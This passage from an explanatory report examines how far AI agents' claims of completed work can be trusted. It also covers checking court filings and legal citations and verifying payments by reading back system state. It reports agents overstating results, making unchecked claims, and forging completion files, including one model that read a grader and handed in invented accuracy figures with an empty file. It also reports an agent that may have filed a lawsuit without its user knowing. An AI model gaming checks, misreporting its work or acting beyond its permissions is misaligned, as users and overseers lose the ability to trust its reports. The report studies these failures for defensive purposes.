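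Yang and colleagues also classified a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. Only 13 claims, about 4%, were wrong about whether or when an action happened or what it changed, the category that would include phantom actions. The false reports typically came after real work. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project. In another, the agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version.

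This suggests that looking for a missing tool call, though worthwhile, would catch few of the false reports that programmers complain about. The set contains only errors that a user noticed, so it doesn't show that phantom actions are rare. A programmer will complain when the same error message reappears, but may never find out that the agent hadn't "reviewed all the files" as it claimed.

After a user objected, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases were much worse.

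The data in a much smaller study of claimed repairs don't fully support its dramatic headline. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, examined AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents work on problems together. One account, azone_god, announces repairs to the platform's software and marks them as passed. The researchers found ten announcements of specific code changes and looked for each change in the named file. Four of the ten failed this check.

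But the paper's breakdown of those failures shows that none of the four changes was clearly missing. Two were in a different file, and one was in a file with the right name in another directory. The fourth was in the named file after all, and the researchers could not reproduce their original verdict. A report that names the wrong file is still faulty, since anyone who follows it will look in the wrong place, but it isn't the same as claiming a repair that never happened.

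Another of the study's checks required the file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement, so an agent that repaired a file and then truthfully announced it could fail. None of the checks ran the software to see whether the repairs worked. The researchers also run the platform and disclose that a human author operates azone_god, so it's unclear how far azone_god's announcements represent a model's own reports. The study supports the advice in its title, but 40% is not a usable estimate of how often agents falsely claim repairs.

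### Claims without a check

An agent can make a true claim without evidence, and comparing its report with the final state of the system will miss these lucky guesses. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a small table of candidates with one important entry missing. The instructions said that a missing entry meant "unknown", not "no", and that the model could look it up with a single tool call. In 64 such cases, the model gave a definite answer without the missing evidence 21 times. Ten of those answers were wrong and 11 happened to be right. Marking only the answers would have given 54 of 64 correct, although only 43 had adequate support.

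When Bronder ran a larger test with new tables, the same model made an unsupported claim in 33 of 512 responses (6%), compared with 33% in the smaller test. The model skipped the lookup and answered anyway in 39 responses, and 33 of those answers (85%) were unsupported. Gemma 4, a model from Google, used the tool all 512 times and made no unsupported claims. We can't infer much about agents at work from either result, because each comes from one version of one model on two kinds of artificial puzzle.

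Bronder also continued each of the 33 conversations in different ways. The model withdrew its claim every time the tool returned an entry that contradicted the answer, but never when the tool returned an uninformative message of the same length. This is good evidence that, at least for this model, an extra turn is useless unless it adds new information.

Agents can make false claims even after looking at the evidence. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a simulation from Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on Project Vend. Agents built on 13 models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email each other. A language model picked out the factual claims in 2,583 emails, and ordinary code compared them with the simulator's log. About 8% of the emails contained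 a false claim.

The false claims included 137 about payments, all of which the agents could have checked with a banking tool that listed their recent transactions. In every case the agent had read that list at some point before making the claim, and in 73% of cases it had done so within the previous simulated day. Another 70 false claims were about products that agents said they had sent to each other, and agents had no tool that could verify these directly.

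Agents seldom checked their claims immediately before writing an email. Of 755 emails with a claim that agents could have settled with a tool, about one in five came right after a check of at least one such claim. Checking didn't seem to help much either. Claims that came right after a relevant check were false 44% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. The difference was no longer statistically clear once Li and colleagues adjusted for the type of claim and the model, and agents may check more when their work is disorganized.

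Ortega's agent reports to the person it works for, while the vending agents were writing to competitors and may have had reasons to mislead them. The 137 false payment claims also don't give a rate of false reporting, because the count doesn't include the agents' true payment claims.

An informal forum post, *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, comes closest to measuring phantom actions directly. The author ran 148 trials on five models and searched their answers for phrases such as "I searched" with no matching tool call. Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Scout each made such claims in 16.7% of trials, Llama 4 Maverick in 7.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2 in none. The author writes that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed, but the post's table shows the same rate for Llama 4 Scout as for Qwen3.

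Each condition had only 6 to 14 trials, so a rate of 7.1% must be one case in 14, and 16.7% is one in six or two in 12. A model with no false claims in 14 trials could still have a true rate as high as 19%. The post shows that some models make false claims, but it has too few trials to rank them.

### Forged evidence of completion

Some agents not only report success falsely but also create the files that a finished task would have produced. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and recorded every command and file change. When tasks depended on each other in a chain, the most common kind of shortcut was "sequence manipulation", which includes forging a step's completion marker or inventing the intermediate files that the step should have created.

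In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the checking script and worked out that the script never opened the trained program. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and handed in an empty file. The submission passed the automatic check, and it would have passed any check that just confirmed the right files existed. Only a recalculation on hidden data exposed it.

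The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). These figures cover six kinds of shortcut, including reading the answers from a file the agent wasn't supposed to use, so they are upper limits on how often the models forged evidence of completion. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains, which is too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one of 2% or 3%. Blocking the shortcuts, for example by removing the file with the answers, cut the rate by 88% without making the agents worse at the tasks.

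False reports also turn up in tests designed for other purposes. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether three agents would leak private data during 12 routine office and personal tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) lists problems noticed in the test records, including mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did. One task was to book a flight, pay for it and put it in a calendar. If an agent mistook an unconfirmed booking for a confirmed one, the error would carry over to the calendar, which would show a flight that the traveller couldn't board.

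An agent that fails before it sends an email can't leak anything in that email, so Baek and colleagues mark the criterion "not applicable" and leave it out of the safety score. They also track how often this happens, because an agent that often breaks down early can look very safe on the few criteria that remain. Studies of false reports need the same precaution, because a count of closing messages omits agents that stop without one.

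### Letting another model read the record

Human reviewers can't read thousands of traces, so companies often ask another language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, with several prompts. He scored them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, and giving them the full task specification didn't help.

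A simple statistical program that counts words and word pairs had an AUROC of about 0.83. Advani also says that it finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review, but that comparison isn't fair, because the published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the program's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. A reviewer who looks at a tenth of the runs in the judge's test can't find more than about 22% of the false successes, however good the judge is. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the program still scores higher on it.

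Yang and colleagues got much better results from a language model. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, with access to the full record, it found 60% of them. With instructions based on their list of common errors, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The model is much newer than Advani's judges, and it had to check claims one at a time instead of giving a single verdict on the whole task. Either difference could explain the improvement. People determined the correct answers for this test by reading the same records the model used, so both would have missed any error that left no sign in them.

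### What "done" is worth

The chance that a task is complete when the agent says "done" depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent completes, *s* the share of completed tasks after which it says "done", and *f* the share of uncompleted tasks after which it says "done" anyway. Then

chance that the task is done = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks, and says "done" after 98% of the tasks it completes and half of those it fails. In 1,000 tasks, it completes 700 and says "done" for 686 of them. It fails the other 300 and says "done" for 150. Of these 836 messages, 686 (82%) are true and 150 (18%) are false. A "done" message therefore raises the probability that a task was completed from 70% to 82%.

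Advani's data allow the same calculation with measured numbers, though tau2-bench provides no figure for *s*, so the table assumes 98%.

| Source of the numbers | *p* | *s* | *f* | Chance that "done" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 70% | 98% | 50% | 82% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 24% | 100% | 76% | 29% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 78% | 98% (assumed) | 47% | 88% |
| tau2-bench, airline | 78% | 98% (assumed) | 45% | 89% |
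| tau2-bench, telecom | 89% | 98% (assumed) | 3% | 99.6% |

The AppWorld row comes from 2,014 reports of success, of which 1,425 were false and 589 true. The models were old, and most of the tasks were too hard for them. Counting the runs that stopped without a status as failures changes *p* to 17% and *f* to 49%, but the chance that a report of success is true stays at 29% because those runs included no such report. The tau2-bench rows leave out the ambiguous messages. Counting all of those as false claims would lower the chance for the three sets of tasks together from 93% to 89%.

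By the formula, a low rate of false reports matters most on difficult work. For "done" to be 99% reliable, an agent that completes 70% of its tasks can say it after at most about 2% of its failures, while an agent that completes 95% can say it after up to 19%.

The value of *s* has little effect on how far to trust "done", but it matters more for judging whether a task is complete when the agent doesn't say "done". In the illustration, such a task has only a 9% chance of being complete. But some agents finish a task and don't report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and act in a physical or simulated space, found that the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes and didn't report it in 201 of them, which puts *s* at about 50%. With *p* at 70% and *f* at 50%, a task without a "done" message would then have a 70% chance of being complete, and someone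 who repeated it might pay a bill twice.

None of these figures applies directly to Ortega's agent, which uses a different model on a different task. A law office that uses such an agent every day could estimate how often the agent's "done" messages are true by picking some at random and looking up each filing, without measuring *p*, *s* or *f* separately. If 46 out of 50 were true, the best estimate would be 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 98%.

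## Checking whether a lawsuit, filing or ruling exists

A law office that looks up a sample of its agent's filings has to know where to look and how much to trust the result. Courts keep public records in many separate systems, and a careless search can miss a real case or seem to confirm an invented one. The procedure is the same whether the claim comes from an agent, a chatbot or a newspaper.

### Finding the case

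1. Write down the court, the parties, the filing date and the docket number, which is the court's own number for the case. A company's name and a city are not enough. For example, two insurance disputes in Los Angeles involved State Farm and invented AI research, one in 2025 and one in 2026. In the first, the lawyers at fault were suing State Farm, and in the second they were defending it. The docket number of the first, 2:24-cv-05205, appears on Law360's *Jacquelyn Jackie Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Company et al* (2024), and it can't be confused with the other.
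2. Test whether the number fits that court's format. *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2026), a complaint from a federal court in North Carolina, has the number 2:26-cv-13-BO-RJ. The 2 is the court's division, 26 the year, "cv" means civil, 13 is the serial number, and the letters at the end are judges' initials. State formats differ. *Verified Complaint* (2024), from a state court in the same state, has a number that begins "23-CVS-", for a civil case in the superior court. A number in the wrong format is a warning sign, although people often leave out zeros or initials. A number in the right format proves little, since the invented ones in *Walters* and *Mata* belonged to other cases.
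3. Search the official docket. For US federal courts this is PACER, an online system that requires an account and charges by the page. State courts have their own portals, some for the whole state and some for a single county. Search for the number first, then separately for each party, because a name search can find a real case whose number somebody copied wrongly.
4. Search the free copies. CourtListener, which the non-profit Free Law Project runs, has a large collection of rulings and federal dockets. Many of its docket entries come from users who bought them on PACER and shared them, so recent ones may be missing. Commercial copies have gaps too, and Law360's docket page warns that PACER may have more documents. A case that turns up in a copy saves the checker a fee. A case that doesn't turn up there may still exist.
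5. Open the document and compare it with the claim. For Maria Ortega's complaint, that means her name as plaintiff, Harbor Property Management as defendant and a claim for $1,800. In *Walters*, the text of the real complaint was enough to refute ChatGPT's version.
6. If doubt remains, ask the clerk's office. For anything important, order a certified copy, on which the clerk attests that it matches the court's record. The certificate covers only the match. A clerk could certify the California order about Kyra the dog, and it would still cite a ruling that does not exist.

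### File stamps and the Notice of Electronic Filing

A copy of a document can show signs that a court received it. On the federal complaint from North Carolina, the clerk's office stamped the first page "FILED", with the date (25 June 2026) and the clerk's name. Under the form's instructions, the clerk's office also fills in the case number. The first page of the state complaint has no stamp, and its case number is blank after "23-CVS-". Somebody wrote that complaint on behalf of a real plaintiff, but a reader can't tell from that copy alone whether anyone filed it.

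The federal courts' electronic filing system also prints the case number, the document's number on the docket and the filing date in a line across each page. An agent can invent this line too, so a stamped copy it supplies as proof is useful mainly for the details a checker can look up.

The Notice of Electronic Filing is better evidence that a document was filed. When a lawyer files a document electronically in a federal court, the court's system emails this notice to the people registered in the case. It includes the case name and number, the time of filing, the text of the docket entry, a link to the document, and a string of characters that the court can use to detect later changes to the document. The notice counts as a receipt if the lawyer reads it in their own inbox, and the lawyer can then use it to find the entry on the docket.

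An electronic filing in a federal court normally takes effect when the system issues the notice, and court staff correct mistakes afterwards. The confirmation from Ortega's filing provider is weaker evidence of a filing, because the clerk still has to accept her complaint. Someone who files on paper may get no notice and should ask for a stamped copy at the window.

### When an empty search proves little

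A search can miss a real case for several reasons. A judge may have sealed it, which can hide the whole docket and prevent the clerk from confirming that the case exists. A complaint that arrives on paper doesn't appear online until staff enter it, and some courts put few of their records online. A clerk may also have typed "Ortego" for "Ortega" or entered Harbor under a longer corporate name, and a search page that needs an exact match will then miss the case.

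The more likely a search is to find a real case, the more strongly an empty result suggests that the case doesn't exist. Suppose Ortega again starts with odds of 4 to 1 (80%) that her agent filed the complaint. If she searches an hour later, when only one real filing in ten would be visible, an empty result lowers those odds to 3.6 to 1, or 78%. If she searches after two weeks, when the portal would show 95% of real filings, an empty result lowers them to 0.2 to 1, or 17%. The percentages are invented to illustrate why the later search gives stronger evidence. After either search, she can accurately report "no case under these names in the county's portal on 3 June", but she doesn't know enough to say "the lawsuit does not exist".

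Court rulings are easier to check in Canada than in the United States. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that CanLII, a free database, covers all Canadian courts and is nearly complete for decisions after 2001. The paper quotes an Ontario tribunal that expected people to verify citations with "a simple search on CanLII". An American court can't reasonably expect the same, because no single free service has every ruling and commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 for a search.

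### Three checks for a citation

A lawyer who cites a ruling implies that it exists, that it contains any words quoted from it, and that it supports the lawyer's argument. Each of these claims needs its own check.

A checker can test whether a cited ruling exists by looking up the volume and page and comparing the case name there with the one in the citation. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a program that confirmed only that the page existed would have passed the citation. A checker could also reject a real ruling because its citation contains a typo. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, describes a brief from before chatbots that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216, when the ruling is in volume 276.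 Searching for the name as well as the number would keep a checker from labeling that ruling fake.

Checking a quotation requires the full text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a court filing that cited a real ruling, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page. The filing quoted two sentences about a lawyer's duty to supervise, but neither appears in the opinion. The *Zubulake* rulings do discuss the general idea, which makes the invented wording harder to doubt.

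The hardest question is whether the ruling supports the argument, and someone has to read the opinion to answer it. The court may have been describing one side's argument, not stating its own conclusion. A later court may have overruled the decision, and CourtListener doesn't show whether that happened. The opinion may also not address the point. *When Citations Mislead?* sorts 3,396 claims about rulings into supported, refuted and not found, with a quarter of them in the last group. A checker who looks only for contradictions would miss the claims in that group that add a plausible detail the ruling never mentions, such as the date of a motion or the trial judge's name.

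### The State Farm filings

In August 2026, lawyers for State Farm admitted citing nonexistent rulings in a dispute over a fire-damaged house in Carson, California. The fake rulings included a 1996 decision of the state's supreme court and a 2014 case involving State Farm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI hallucinated case law in insurance company's filings* (2026). The homeowner's lawyer, Michael Shaolian, was the first to notice. The lawyer responsible, who worked for an outside firm, told the court that she had used a legal AI product called Irys and had not checked the citations.

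*Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, a post by Brinsa on a commentary blog, reports that the lawyer said she had believed Irys was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. She was mistaken, and the invented authorities had spread across eight filings. The Los Angeles Times article doesn't mention this belief, so the details rest on Brinsa's account.

If that account is right, she knew that citations needed checking and thought the software had done it, whereas Schwartz, in *Mata*, thought ChatGPT was a search engine. She could have tested whether the software had checked them by asking for the database record behind each citation and opening a few, since a tool that had looked up a ruling could link to it.

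Even a real connection to Westlaw would not have made the citations safe to file unread. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, a study of commercial research products by Magesh and colleagues, found that vendors were overstating when they advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations or claimed to have eliminated hallucinations.

*State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that requires a notice to the State Bar of California, which disciplines lawyers. Published accounts of the case differ on dates. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, dates the incident to 31 March, while the Los Angeles Times places the filings in August. The date stamps on the eight filings would show whether any were filed before August.

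### How well software checks citations

Liu and colleagues at Princeton measured how well AI models can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and altered half of them. They made five kinds of changes: a citation to a nonexistent case, a case name that doesn't match the citation, a wrong page number, a changed quotation and a misstated holding. They also added 300 model-written statements about what real cases decided, only 42 of which were correct.

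Five models then looked for the errors in a test set of 390 items, first without tools and then as agents that could search CourtListener and the web. Each agent listed the citations, quotations and holdings in the excerpt and marked each one correct, hallucinated or pending as it worked. An agent could take up to 30 steps.

In the first version of the study, from May 2026, GPT-5 with search found 82.8% of the errors. About 48% of the passages it flagged contained an error, a figure inferred from that version's combined accuracy score. In the revised version, it found 84.4% of the errors, and 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. The table gives the revised results, including a separate test of Claude Code, which ran the search with its own software.

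| Model | Errors found without search | Errors found with search | Share of flags that were right, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Search helped every model find more errors, but about six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Some flags scored as false alarms may have been correct, because the agents also found more than ten typing errors that the original authors had made, and the scoring presumably counted only the errors that the researchers had inserted. Those typing errors are too few to change the result much. In ordinary briefs, where far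 fewer citations are wrong, an even larger share of flags would be false alarms.

Some false alarms came from treating an empty search as proof that a citation was invented. The test contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 65.9% of them hallucinated, and GPT-5 called 25.0% hallucinated. GPT-5 did better by confirming 40 of the citations through other searches and correctly leaving 33 unresolved when it lacked the evidence to decide.

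GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Half of the excerpts had at most two citations, but the longest brief collected had over 1,000, so checking a whole brief this way could be expensive.

Wrong page numbers were the hardest kind of error to catch. GPT-5 caught 18.2% of them in the May version and 52.8% in the revised one. Liu and colleagues attribute the May result to missing information rather than to the model, because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed volumes. But Verma's experiment suggests that missing information is only part of the problem.

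Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, corrupted some of them, and gave 14 model configurations each passage with the text it cited. If the citation named a page, the model received that page. The model only had to decide whether the text supported the passage. The models detected 93% to 100% of citations that had been changed to an unrelated case. When Verma kept the right case but changed the page, the detection rate was only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page on the same subject even if it didn't support the specific point.

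Some of these misses may not be mistakes, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample disagreed with the expected answer 12% to 16% of the time, which seems too little to explain most of the misses.

When asked to be stricter about the page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The choice of model involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a brief has 50 citations, two of them to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would flag an average of 1.6 of the two errors, along with about seven good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about one error and two or three good citations. Either model could help a lawyer decide what to read first, but the lawyer would still need to read the other citations.

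It isn't clear that newer models need less checking. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were invented or mismatched, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Free users got these models by default, so paying customers may have fared better. The later models also cited more rulings per document, and those rulings were less famous, which makes them more likely to be missing from a free database.

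### The Moltbook lawsuit

In February 2026, news sites reported that an AI agent had sued a human. The agent supposedly came from Moltbook, a social network that opened on 28 January and where only AI agents were meant to post. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, built it on OpenClaw, and within a week it had over 1.5 million registered agents, according to VnExpress' *Moltbook*. The agents discussed consciousness, complained about their owners and founded religions, and people shared screenshots of the strangest posts.

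Kenh14's *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa*, a Vietnamese article whose title means "An AI takes a human to court", has the most detail about the lawsuit. The agent reportedly sought $100 from a person said to have used its unpaid work on a joint project, treated it badly and obstructed its contributions. It reportedly sued in Orange County, North Carolina, through a "next friend", a person who sues on behalf of someone who legally can't, such as a child. Software has no legal standing to sue in the United States, so a court would probably dismiss the case, but somebody could still have filed it.

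The news coverage doesn't settle whether a court received the complaint. Kenh14 first attributes the story to "shared information" but later treats the filing as fact. Neither it nor VnExpress gives a docket number or names the parties. VnExpress dates the complaint to 1 February, a Sunday, when the clerk's office would have been closed, so that may be the date of an electronic submission or of the first posts about it. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook*, from the trade press, published "what appeared to be a lawsuit" and dismissed the whole thing as a stunt, though a stunt can still involve a real filing.

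At least one report seems to have presented a threat to sue as an actual lawsuit. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* states that an agent "officially" filed suit over emotional distress and unpaid overtime, but it describes its source as a viral post threatening legal action. This may not be the same agent as the one in North Carolina.

The best apparent evidence for a filing comes from Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events. It offered a contract on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February, with each "Yes" share paying a dollar if that happened. The last trades listed by Struct, a site with Polymarket trading data, priced "Yes" at 99.9 cents, so traders evidently considered the matter settled. Struct doesn't show the official outcome, which remains unconfirmed. Even a "Yes" outcome wouldn't prove that a suit was filed. The contract's main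 source was court records, but it also accepted "a consensus of credible reporting", so traders could have been relying on the same news stories.

Anyone can propose the outcome of a Polymarket contract by putting down a $750 deposit, and if somebody disputes it, holders of a digital token called UMA vote, so the outcome isn't a court finding. CoinDesk (2025) describes a contract about a deal between Ukraine and the United States that paid out as "Yes" before anyone had confirmed a deal. Another contract was about whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. It resolved as "No", although Strategy reported selling 32 bitcoin in the last days of May. Two traders sued over that result, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

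The most direct check is to search North Carolina's court records for a case filed around 1 February seeking $100 from a person, and then ask the clerk in Orange County. Other states, including California, also have an Orange County, but searching their records wouldn't settle whether this case exists. Searching by the plaintiff's name could miss the case, because the clerk may have entered it under the next friend's name instead of the agent's. The filing is unconfirmed until someone produces a docket number or a clerk's answer, but nothing in the reports shows that it was invented, and $100 complaints are easy to file.

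### Who wrote the complaint and who decided to sue

If the court does have the complaint, the docket should show who filed it, but it can't show who composed the text. The reports say that a next friend filed it, so a person took part, and that person's name and signature should be on the docket. Courts often don't need to know who composed a filing. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reported that a California appeals court held the lawyer who signed a brief with false quotations responsible for it, whether or not AI had written it. Establishing who wrote the Moltbook complaint would require drafts, chat logs or sworn testimony, like the records that showed what ChatGPT wrote in *Walters*.

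The person who filed the complaint may also have had a financial reason to do so. The Polymarket contract counted a lawsuit that a human filed on an agent's behalf, even if a court threw it out immediately, so it could pay "Yes" without any agent having wanted to sue. Traders exchanged about $663,000 on the contract, and a holder of "Yes" shares could have profited from a complaint that cost little to prepare. There is no evidence that the filer held any such shares.

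Whether an agent decided to sue is the hardest of the three questions, and a post on Moltbook couldn't answer it. Infostart's *Kitört a pánik az AI közösségi médium miatt, aztán megvette a Meta* (2026) reports an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents. The site didn't check whether an "agent" was a model or a person using a script. For a time, anyone could also reach its database without logging in and change posts that were already online. An agent's announcement that it planned to sue could therefore have come from its owner, or from a stranger who edited it later. (Meta has since bought the site.)

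Verified accounts could be faked too. An account in the name of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, posted on Moltbook after Grok's real Twitter account had confirmed it. Scott Alexander writes in *Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a person later admitted to arranging this with "an exploit".

Alexander proposes judging such posts by whether they have real causes and real effects, which avoids having to decide whether an agent means what it writes. If an agent complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project, he would ask whether it works on one and whether it is more likely to complain when the work goes badly. If agents found a religion that forbids tool calls on the Sabbath, he would ask whether they stop making them in their ordinary work. One agent thanked another for a better way of working and recalled that it "used to spend weeks" debating software design. Alexander took this for a real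 effect until he noticed that Moltbook's agents had existed for only a few weeks.

The test separates the lawsuit's cause from its effects, which are conflated in the headlines. The real cause would be a joint software project in which the agent did work and a person refused to credit it, and project records could confirm this. The real effects would be a docket entry, a summons and a defendant who has to respond. A person could produce all of these effects by filing a complaint about a project that never existed, in which case the lawsuit would be real but the grievance invented. Conversely, an agent might have drafted the complaint by itself after a real dispute, and nobody might ever have taken it to court.

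In November 2026, news sites reported that Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, was seeking $75,000 from Meta in the Oconee County court. Facebook had suspended his business pages after he gave access to "Baby Mia", an agent on Meta's own Muse platform. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* reports that the agent helped prepare the lawsuit, while etailment's *Metas KI-Agent Baby Mia verklagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar* (2026) reports that the agent filed it. Both accounts are based on 404 Media's story, so they are not independent, and the difference may have arisen when one site retold another's story.

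Heute's *KI-Agent klagt seinen Schöpfer Meta* quotes Thomas as saying that he did nothing himself and left the whole matter to the agent. He also agreed to a privacy release so that a senator's office could help him, and IBTimes UK reports that using AI gave him the confidence to sue. The agent may have suggested the lawsuit and written every page while Thomas approved it, or it may have submitted the complaint before he knew. The court's file should show who signed the complaint, but finding out who decided to file it would require reading Thomas's instructions and the agent's tool calls in chronological order.

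## Checking an action by reading the state of the external system

Looking up a lawsuit on a docket is one way to read back the result of an action. Most of an agent's actions take effect somewhere less public, such as a bank account, a mailbox or a customer database, but software can often query these within seconds.

### Why a success result is not enough

*When Tools Lie*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes several ordinary faults that can make a tool return success when the job isn't done. A server may put a request in a queue and answer "200 OK", the web's standard code for success, even though the program that should process the queue has crashed. A mail service may report success as soon as a message enters its outgoing queue, but the recipient's spam filter may later discard it. A tool that creates an invoice and emails it may return a single success value even if the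 email failed.

Conversely, an action may have succeeded even though the agent sees only a timeout. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool call atomic if its response faithfully reflects the change in the external system. They study four faults that break this link:

- The request times out after the server has started or finished the work.
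- The change takes effect, but queries don't show it yet.
- Only part of the change takes effect.
- The request conflicts with a change that someone else made after the agent last looked.

### The read-back, step by step

Suppose Maria Ortega asks her agent to pay $75 to a process server, a person who delivers court papers to the defendant. She paid the same person $75 last month for something else. The software around the agent can check the new payment as follows:

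1. State the postcondition before acting. Here, the bank's ledger must contain exactly one new payment of $75 from Ortega's account to the process server.
2. Record the starting state. The ledger already shows last month's payment, which a later search could otherwise mistake for the new one.
3. Create an idempotency key, save it and send the request with it. The key is a label for one intended action. A service that supports keys acts on each key only once, and answers any repeat with the original result.
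4. Query the ledger through a separate read-only path until the postcondition holds or a deadline passes. Reading can't move money, so the software can safely repeat this step.
5. Return "true" if the postcondition holds, "false" if the evidence rules the payment out, and "unknown" otherwise. An empty result just after a timeout normally means "unknown", because the payment may still be on its way.
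6. Decide what to do. After "true", report the payment and stop. After "false", send the request again with the same key. After "unknown", wait and query again. If the deadline passes, resend with the same key if the service supports keys, and ask a person if it doesn't.

Now suppose the request times out. The table gives the number of new payments that the process server will eventually receive.

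| What happened to the first request | Agent retries at once, no key | Agent checks the ledger, then retries if it finds nothing, no key | Agent retries with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never reached the bank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bank paid, but its answer went missing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It is in a queue, and the bank pays after the agent's retry | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that treats every timeout as a failure pays $150 in two of the three cases. Checking the ledger first prevents only one of these double payments.

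### When the request is still on its way

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can prevent the double payment in the last row unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in the queue. The agent sees a timeout and an empty ledger whether its request is lost or only late. If the request is lost, the agent must send another to pay the bill, so any policy that reliably pays the bill must resend at some point. If the request is only late and is still in the queue at that point, the agent will also resend, because it has seen the same thing, and the bank will make both payments.

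Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Suppose a bank processes or drops every request within five minutes and its ledger lags by at most three. If the ledger shows no payment after eight minutes, the bank didn't make one. But Li notes that few services publish such a limit. In one of Li's tests, the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. With that distribution, about 13% of late requests would still be outstanding after an hour.

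Li ran nine recent models in a simulator with six services, including billing, email and social media, and compared the results with a hidden record of everything the services did. Normally, the models were instructed to make each action happen exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the response was missing, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the request was still on its way, the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. They caused one in 74% of runs when the network delivered a request twice, a fault that returns an ordinary success result and so gives the agent no reason to check.

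Adding idempotency keys to every service cut the overall rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. This is a good reason for the surrounding software to create and store the key instead of leaving it to the model. When the software did this, 99% of runs completed the task without repeating anything.

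In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. If Ortega's agent did the same, "I have paid the process server" would be true but leave out the second payment.

### A test of checking before retrying

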